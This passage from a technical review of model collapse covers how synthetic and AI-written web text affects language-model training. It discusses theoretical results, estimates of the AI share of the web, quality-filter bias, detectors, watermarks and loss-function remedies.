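More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With $\beta$ at 1.5 and $k$ at 10,000, the missing items make up about 0.8% of natural text, which the learner will always fail on. Additional synthetic samples stop helping at around $k^\beta$, or one million. A cut-off appears even if the developer samples faithfully, because the generator learned from a finite sample. When each generation trains on the same amount of data, the damage grows in proportion to the number of generations.

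A small share of natural data eventually solves this problem, because it contains the missing items. If natural data makes up a share $\pi$ of the samples, the error starts to fall again after about $k^\beta/\pi$ samples, or 50 million in the example with a 2% share. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this share by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over several generations on its own completions of Wikipedia passages. The second generation of synthetic data was much less useful than the first, but adding 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

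A model can recover fully only when each item has one right answer, as in arithmetic. Ordinary prose can continue in many ways, and a model has to learn how probable each continuation is. If synthetic text contains those continuations in the wrong proportions, it keeps distorting the probabilities the model learns, however much of the mixture the model trains on.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove this for linear regression. In the simplest case, natural data follows a line with slope $w$, while synthetic data follows a line with slope $w+\delta$ and makes up a share $p$ of the total. With unlimited data, a model fitted to the mixture learns the slope $w+p\delta$, so its squared error is proportional to

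$$(p\,\delta)^2$$

According to the paper's abstract, even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger training sets no longer improve performance. This is correct, but the remaining error is only one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would cause. Suppose that purely synthetic training gives an error of 1, and that the usual error from limited data is $100/T$ for $T$ samples. The error from synthetic data then exceeds the error from limited data only after a million samples if 1% of the data is synthetic, and after about 1,100 if 30% is. A small share of synthetic data therefore mainly harms developers who have so much data that almost no other error remains.

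Model size also affects collapse. In a simplified version of neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues found that collapse is worse in larger models when the synthetic data differs a lot from the natural data. This trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

### Why pretraining experiments only partly agree

In pretraining experiments by Kang and colleagues, models trained on mixtures with one third rephrased text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, although large shares of textbook-style text raised the loss. This suggests that a small share of synthetic text does not generally do noticeable harm, since the experiments should have detected it.

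Part of the explanation is that *Strong Model Collapse* counts any training data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data, whoever wrote it. Unfiltered web pages also differ from the patents and novels that Kang and colleagues used as tests. Rephrasing may move a corpus closer to such texts, in which case the synthetic data reduces the mismatch rather than adding to it.

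The generator used by Kang and colleagues had also already trained on a separate, much larger corpus, and when it rephrased text, source documents supplied the content. In models of collapse, the generator learns only from the same data as its successors. *A Tale of Tails* itself predicts that synthetic data helps when natural data is scarce, up to a plateau. A run of 200 billion tokens may be too short to reach that plateau, and a single round can't show how errors build up over generations.

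### Eight definitions of collapse

The researchers also disagree about the meaning of the word. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

| What the researchers measure | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on natural data | A catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit |
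| Shape of the distribution | Variety shrinks towards zero, the tail disappears, common types of data vanish or blur together, or the model produces things that natural data never contains |
| Value of more data | Error no longer falls with more data as it does for natural data |

Whether the results above count as collapse depends on the definition. In linear regression, accumulation causes collapse if collapse means any rise in error, but not if it means error that grows without limit. A 1% share of synthetic data causes collapse by the last definition in the table even when its effect is too small to notice.

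Schaeffer and colleagues describe how two groups drew opposite conclusions from one chart. It showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round of training on accumulated data and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, considered this a collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

Definitions can also change within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the average distance between the fitted Gaussian and the true one grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the fitted mean, which moves further from the true value with each round, rather than from the shrinking variance. As with the variance, a few extreme runs dominate this average. In a typical run, the mean soon stops moving because hardly any variance is left.

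How long collapse takes also depends on what researchers measure. In the word-frequency example, the number of rounds before only one word remains is roughly proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that at the scale of the public web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse was approaching. But the rarest words start to disappear in the first round, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly the tail is lost.

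*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in image models trained by replacement. The overall variance would take an extremely large number of rounds to vanish, but the images quickly lost quality and variety. They gathered into tight clusters, and within several rounds the models mostly copied their training images. Larger training sets delayed this change.

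Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that models trained on accumulating data will not get catastrophically worse, but will lose some of the tail, by an unknown amount. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this conclusion doesn't come from a neutral party, though the language-model results support the claim that catastrophic decline won't occur. The stronger claims still appear in some later papers. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. However, a model that has lost a word can learn it again from any natural text that contains it, though not from its own output.

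### How much new natural data is enough?

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that a simple statistical language model trained only on synthetic data is certain to collapse, and that developers who mix in natural data still have to limit the amount of synthetic data carefully. Later work has made that limit more precise, at least for Gaussians.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study accumulation when new natural data keeps arriving but nobody can tell it from the synthetic data. In round $t$, a batch of $n_t$ new points joins the pool, which then holds $N_{t+1}$ points. A share $\alpha_t$ of the batch comes from the latest fitted Gaussian and the rest from the true one. The next fit treats every point in the pool alike. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated mean and variance approach the true values if, and only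 if,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

The amount of new natural data in each round, as a share of the whole pool, must add up over the rounds to a total that grows without limit. Any fixed share of natural data in each batch, even 1%, meets this condition.

The share of natural data can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. With batches of equal size, a share of about $1/\ln t$ in round $t$ is enough, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is not. After 10,000 rounds, the first is still 11%, while the second has fallen to 1%. The share can fall faster if the corpus grows faster. If the corpus doubles each round, every new batch makes up half of it, and even a share of $1/t$ is enough.

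If no natural data is added after the first round, the mean's expected squared error stays between one and two times its initial value. This is consistent with the factor of 1.64 that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found.

The theorem describes an unlimited number of rounds, and the error can fall very slowly. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with purely natural data. Above one half, it falls as $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is the synthetic fraction. At 90% synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much. In simulations that began with 20 natural points, the error at 90% synthetic rose by a quarter before it began to fall.

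Detecting synthetic data becomes valuable in that range. A pool of a million points that is 90% synthetic contains about 100,000 natural ones, but in the simulations, estimates of the mean from the whole pool were only about as good as estimates from 100 natural points alone. Turgeman and Tirer also trained image models repeatedly on mixtures of natural and generated images. The results broadly followed the theory, except that the images eventually stopped improving when the synthetic share was high.

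This seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, in which any fixed share of synthetic data leaves a permanent error. The results differ because Dohmatob and colleagues give the synthetic data a fixed distortion, while Turgeman and Tirer generate it from the latest estimate, so its distortion shrinks as the estimate improves.

Real generators fall between the two. Newer ones may know more, but developers still tend to sample at low temperatures from models that post-training has already narrowed. Suppose half of every new corpus is natural text, in which "boiling" has a probability of 70%, and the latest model writes the other half at a temperature of 0.5. Even with unlimited samples, "boiling" settles at about 83%. The natural text keeps "empty" from disappearing, but the probability of "empty" never returns to 30%. Turgeman and Tirer's theorem therefore gives good reason to expect new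 natural data to prevent total collapse, but much less reason to expect it to restore the original distribution.

### Verification as a source of new information

Like natural text, external checks can correct a generator. A program that runs code, a proof checker or a comparison with a source document can reject wrong outputs, which adds information the generator didn't have. Feng and colleagues argue for this approach in a 2025 conference paper, *Beyond model collapse: Scaling up with synthesized data requires verification*.

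The benefit depends on how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. The precision formula given earlier for harm filters applies here too, with right answers in place of dangerous documents. Suppose that 60% of the answers are right, and that the verifier accepts 95% of these and 20% of the wrong ones. About 88% of the accepted answers are then right. If the next model learns to be right 88% of the time and the same verifier checks its answers, the figure rises to 97%. The same loop that degraded the Gaussian therefore improves the answers here. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, nothing improves. This is a risk when a model checks its own work, because it may accept its mistakes for the same reason it made them.

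Even a perfect verifier can only filter the outputs it receives, and filtering may make them less varied. If a generator solves 90% of 500 easy problems and 10% of 500 hard ones, keeping only the correct solutions leaves 450 easy problems and 50 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from half to a tenth. The developer can restore the balance by having the generator attempt the hard problems more often, but this doesn't help with problems it never solves.

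Much of a pretraining corpus also can't be checked against a right answer. A verifier can compare the dates in a rewritten page with the source, but there is no single correct way to describe a ferry. For such material, a developer can select for variety instead. Shi and colleagues chose subsets of images that differed more from one another, which slowed the shift towards copying and kept the images better and more varied over repeated rounds. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied rigorously how well such selection methods work.

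## Is AI-written text on the web degrading new models?

AI-written pages now make up between a tenth and a quarter of the crawlable web, depending on how researchers count them. The available tests do not show that these pages have made newer models worse. But the most direct test dates from 2024, when there were far fewer of these pages, and it used general benchmarks that could miss a gradual loss of rare facts, languages and styles.

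### How much of the web is AI-written?

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the US-based Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or editing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met that threshold. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

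The 35% comes from a much smaller and less representative set of pages. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. That leaves at most 1,500 pages from the July 2026 sample, some of them published before ChatGPT's release. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than small businesses do.

The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When Pew ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version too, the two detectors agreed on 96% of them, mostly because both classed the great majority as human. Pew reported a kappa of 0.61, which measures agreement beyond chance. If both detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, this implies that each flagged only about 63% of the pages the other did. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the classification of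 any single page.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, arrived at a much higher figure. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from crawls between 2019 and August 2026, and estimate that 24% of pages in the last crawl contained AI-written or AI-edited text. They combined two detectors and corrected for their errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

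$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

where $q$ is the share of pages the detector flags, $f$ the share of human pages it flags wrongly, $s$ the share of AI pages it catches, and $\theta$ the true share. Pages from before 2022 supply $f$, since nearly every flag on them must be a mistake. Test sets of known origin supply $s$.

This correction explains little of the gap between the two estimates. If Pew's detector caught 72.5% of AI text, which is Visokay and colleagues' figure for English, Pew's estimate would rise only from 10% to 12.6%. The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens, which excluded 42% of the pages Common Crawl had collected. If Pew's sample contained the same proportion of these pages and the detector flagged none of them, the 12.6% would become about 22%. That is still below the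 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages, the only pages Pew examined.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted only new pages. For each page, it tested the longest paragraph of the oldest copy in the Internet Archive.

| Estimate | Pages counted | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
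| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, English only | August 2026 | 33% |

The AI-written share of all web pages can keep rising even if the share among new pages does not. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the company Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Their own figure for all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year over a similar period, having previously risen by 4.6 points a year. Because new pages have a higher AI share than older ones, adding them will keep raising the overall share until it matches the share among new pages.

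### From web pages to a training corpus

These figures don't measure the AI share of a training corpus, because developers pool crawls from many years, most of them before ChatGPT. If a developer took equal amounts of text from each year from 2019 to 2026, the AI share before filtering would be about 7%, based on the trend that Visokay and colleagues report.

Filtering then raises or lowers that share. If the filter keeps AI-written pages $r$ times as often as human ones, a share $a$ becomes

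$$a' = \frac{r\,a}{r\,a + 1 - a}$$

A filter that kept AI-written pages half as often as human-written ones would reduce the AI-written share from 7% to under 4%, and one that kept them twice as often would raise it to 13%. No study cited here measures this ratio, $r$, for ordinary AI-written pages. Developers also add their own synthetic text, which made up 40% or more of the data for some models described earlier. In those corpora, AI text from the web is a small part of the model-written total.

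### Tests on real crawls

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) describes the most direct test. Engineers trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 web crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model, and compared their average benchmark scores. Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the most recent were among the best.

To see whether AI text might be involved, the engineers counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these terms was stable until early 2023 and then rose steeply. More AI text therefore coincided with better models, and Hugging Face concluded that such text did not seem to do drastic harm. Hugging Face later made the stronger claim, mentioned in the opening section, that it found no degradation.

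The phrase count cannot separate AI text from other changes between crawls. Many AI-written pages contain none of the seven phrases, and people also write "dive into". The engineers looked for other causes of the differences between crawls, such as changes in the most common websites, but found no conclusive explanation. AI text could have done some harm that other changes in the crawls outweighed.

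The share of AI text was also low. Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 7% of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, and .com has more of it than other domains. Hugging Face warned that its result might not hold for much larger training runs.

Later work uses newer crawls but was not designed to answer this question. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes further training of six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages collected between early 2024 and mid-2025. It reports that the models gained new knowledge without catastrophic forgetting (severe loss of what they already knew), so web text from those years evidently remains usable. But the researchers did not also train on the same text with the AI-written pages removed, so the models might have learned more without those pages.

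*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that documents in three large filtered web corpora have become longer over time and compress to a smaller fraction of their original size. The change in compression could come from more repetitive writing or from greater length alone, since a long document gives a compression program more chances to reuse a phrase.

### Why the web is not a closed loop

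Unlike the researchers whose experiments produced severe collapse, developers keep their old web crawls. People also still publish text they wrote themselves. Even in Visokay and colleagues' higher estimate, two thirds of English pages and more than four fifths of pages in other languages contain no AI text.

The web also mixes the output of many models. Suppose that five models each get a fifth of all facts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, three or more of them will be wrong about only 6% of facts, so the right answer would usually be the most common one in training data drawn equally from all five. If they all make the same mistakes, all five will be wrong about the same 20% of facts. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the view that mixing models helps, using models that differed because they were trained on different data.

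Interaction between models can also worsen degradation. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes simulations by Gao and Li in which an image model and a text model learned from each other, and small shifts built up until both became unstable. Most such studies cover only a pair of small models, so they are a poor guide to a web with dozens of large ones.

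People also add new information to some of these pages. The detectors count AI-edited pages as well as fully generated ones. If the grandson in the ferry example dictated his memories to a chatbot and published the edited version, a detector might flag the page, but its facts would still be new to any model. This resembles the rephrasing that developers do on purpose, which usually helps. Other pages add little to what was already in the chatbot's training data. Dolezal and colleagues think that money drives most AI publishing, and a website owner who wants clicks has little reason to check obscure facts.

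Finally, developers filter the web again each time they build a corpus. They delete near-duplicates, which catches sites that publish thousands of pages from one template. They also discard pages that quality classifiers score low. Whether this second step helps depends on which text the classifiers score highly.

### Filters that favour AI prose

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA.

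| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

The average gain from rewriting is small, but at the usual cutoff of 3 it was enough to let in another 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier. FineWeb-Edu normally keeps about 8% of its source text, so a page was nearly twice as likely to get in after a model had rewritten it. If all AI-written pages had that advantage, the 7% share in the earlier example would rise to about 12%.

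AI-written pages on the web probably don't all get higher scores from educational classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked for rewrites in Wikipedia's style, whereas much AI text on the web is advertising, which such a classifier should mark down. Some of the rewritten pages may also deserve their higher scores because they explain things more clearly. To check the scale, the researchers had people rate 100 pages using the same instructions as the large model whose ratings train these classifiers. The people's scores were 0.77 points lower on average, but the typical difference may be smaller because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

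Developers can strengthen this preference without meaning to. DCLM's classifier learned partly from synthetic answers, as the opening section described. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another filter, for which Mixtral wrote most of the examples of good text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) finds that learned quality classifiers give some machine-generated pages higher scores than genuine ones.

This could create a feedback loop. A model rates or writes the classifier's training examples, the classifier learns to favour similar prose, and the next model trains on what the classifier keeps. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-Filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2025) provides evidence for the last step. Small differences between filtering pipelines leave traces in a corpus's formatting, vocabulary and subjects. A classifier trained to tell the corpora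 apart could also identify a model's training corpus from the model's writing alone. None of these studies covers the whole loop over several generations of models.

### Shared habits and missing rarities

AI-written pages are already changing the web in ways that a general benchmark would not measure. In Pew's data, the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common between early 2023 and early 2026, and em dashes became about twice as common. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. But the average similarity was only 0.07 for AI-written pages and 0.05 for other pages, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so most pairs of AI-written pages still had little in common.

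The tests found no significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style as the share of AI-written text grew. This is mildly reassuring, but each test compared only 33 monthly samples, too few to detect a weak trend, and monthly averages can hide mistakes that many models share on a few subjects.

Pages that hold rare knowledge may be the most exposed to change. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. About 12% of pages on the most central sites, such as those of the European Union and the Internet Archive, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The two lowest of their six groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, accounted for nearly four fifths of the total increase in AI text. If the owner of such a site replaces a detailed page with generic AI text, the web may lose the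 only source for some facts, although the old version survives if an earlier crawl saved it.

Researchers can't yet measure the problem well in less common languages. The estimated AI share is lower on pages with no English (17%), but the only detector used on those pages caught just 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test set. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered. Machine-generated text can also more easily outweigh natural text in a small language. If the web holds 10 million tokens of natural text in a language, a single company could reduce the natural share to a tenth by publishing 90 million tokens of machine translation, and English benchmark scores would not change.

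FineWeb's benchmarks did not measure accuracy on rare subjects, which Xie and Hu expect to fall early in a collapse. Models trained on only 27 billion tokens also learn few rare facts in the first place.

### Dated archives

The simplest protection is to keep text that was crawled before ChatGPT's release. These archives contain very little AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. The crawl date is more useful than the publication date, because most pages carry no publication date and a website owner can rewrite a page without updating the date.

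An archive of old web pages has no information about later events, and it becomes outdated in subtler ways too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports that a model's predictions get steadily worse as the gap between its training text and test text grows. The loss is greater for a model trained on old text and tested on new text than for the reverse. Developers need to keep archives in the training mixture permanently, but they still have to collect new pages.

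### Detectors

A detector could remove AI text from those new pages, but its error rate varies widely by type of page. At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram wrongly flagged as AI-written 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Website templates seemed to trigger many of these mistakes.

This filter would cut the share of AI-written pages among English-only pages today from 33% to about 12%, and roughly one in nine of the pages it removed would be written by humans. On mixed-language pages, humans would have written about 60% of what it removed. A developer who applied it to the whole web would lose a lot of the human-written text that is hardest to replace.

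Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the AI text in one large English test set, compared with 72% for the open version, but its price per word limited how much text they could test. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that large general models can also identify AI authors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well on stories from after their training data ended as on older fiction, so they were not simply recognising texts they had seen. Changing every year mentioned in a document to 2026 did not affect their verdicts.

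These models would cost far too much to run over trillions of tokens, but a developer could use them to label training examples for a smaller classifier. Deciding what to delete is harder. Authorship is a poor measure of a page's value when a person supplied the facts and a model wrote the text, and developers who pay to generate synthetic text have no reason to discard good AI-written pages.

### Watermarks and proof of origin

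A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. As the model writes, its software slightly favours a secret set of words that keeps changing. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of these words than chance would explain. A developer could then remove its own models' output from a crawl with few mistakes.

Watermarking works only for text from models whose owners add the watermark. Anyone running an open model can leave it out, and rewording a text can destroy it. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws requiring watermarks will be enough, because people can easily get round them. They suggest verifying human origin instead, with cryptographic records like those that some cameras and editing programs attach to images. For text, such a record could show who published a page and when, but not whether the author had copied the words from a chatbot.

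### Changing the training loss

Developers could also leave the AI text in and change how a model learns from it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, start from the observation that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself. Their loss function ignores every token that the model already predicts with a probability $p$ above a threshold $\gamma$:

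$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives "boiling" a probability of 0.95 learns nothing from seeing it again, but still learns from the less likely "empty". This helps keep common words from crowding out rare ones. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in the paper's Gaussian example 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

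The researchers tested the method on small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added new human text. Over the six stages, the human share of the data fell from 100% to about 15%. They report that models trained with the new loss tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

This test is more realistic than one that discards all the human text, but it is still very different from training on a web crawl. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on small datasets, with ten passes over the data at each stage, and all the synthetic text came from the model's own line. Their results also suggest that the signal is specific to that line. The fine-tuned Llama model was more confident about its own text than about unseen text, but the original Llama model was not when tested on the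 same two sets. Most AI text on the web comes from other companies' models, so a new model may not have this excess confidence for the loss function to act on.
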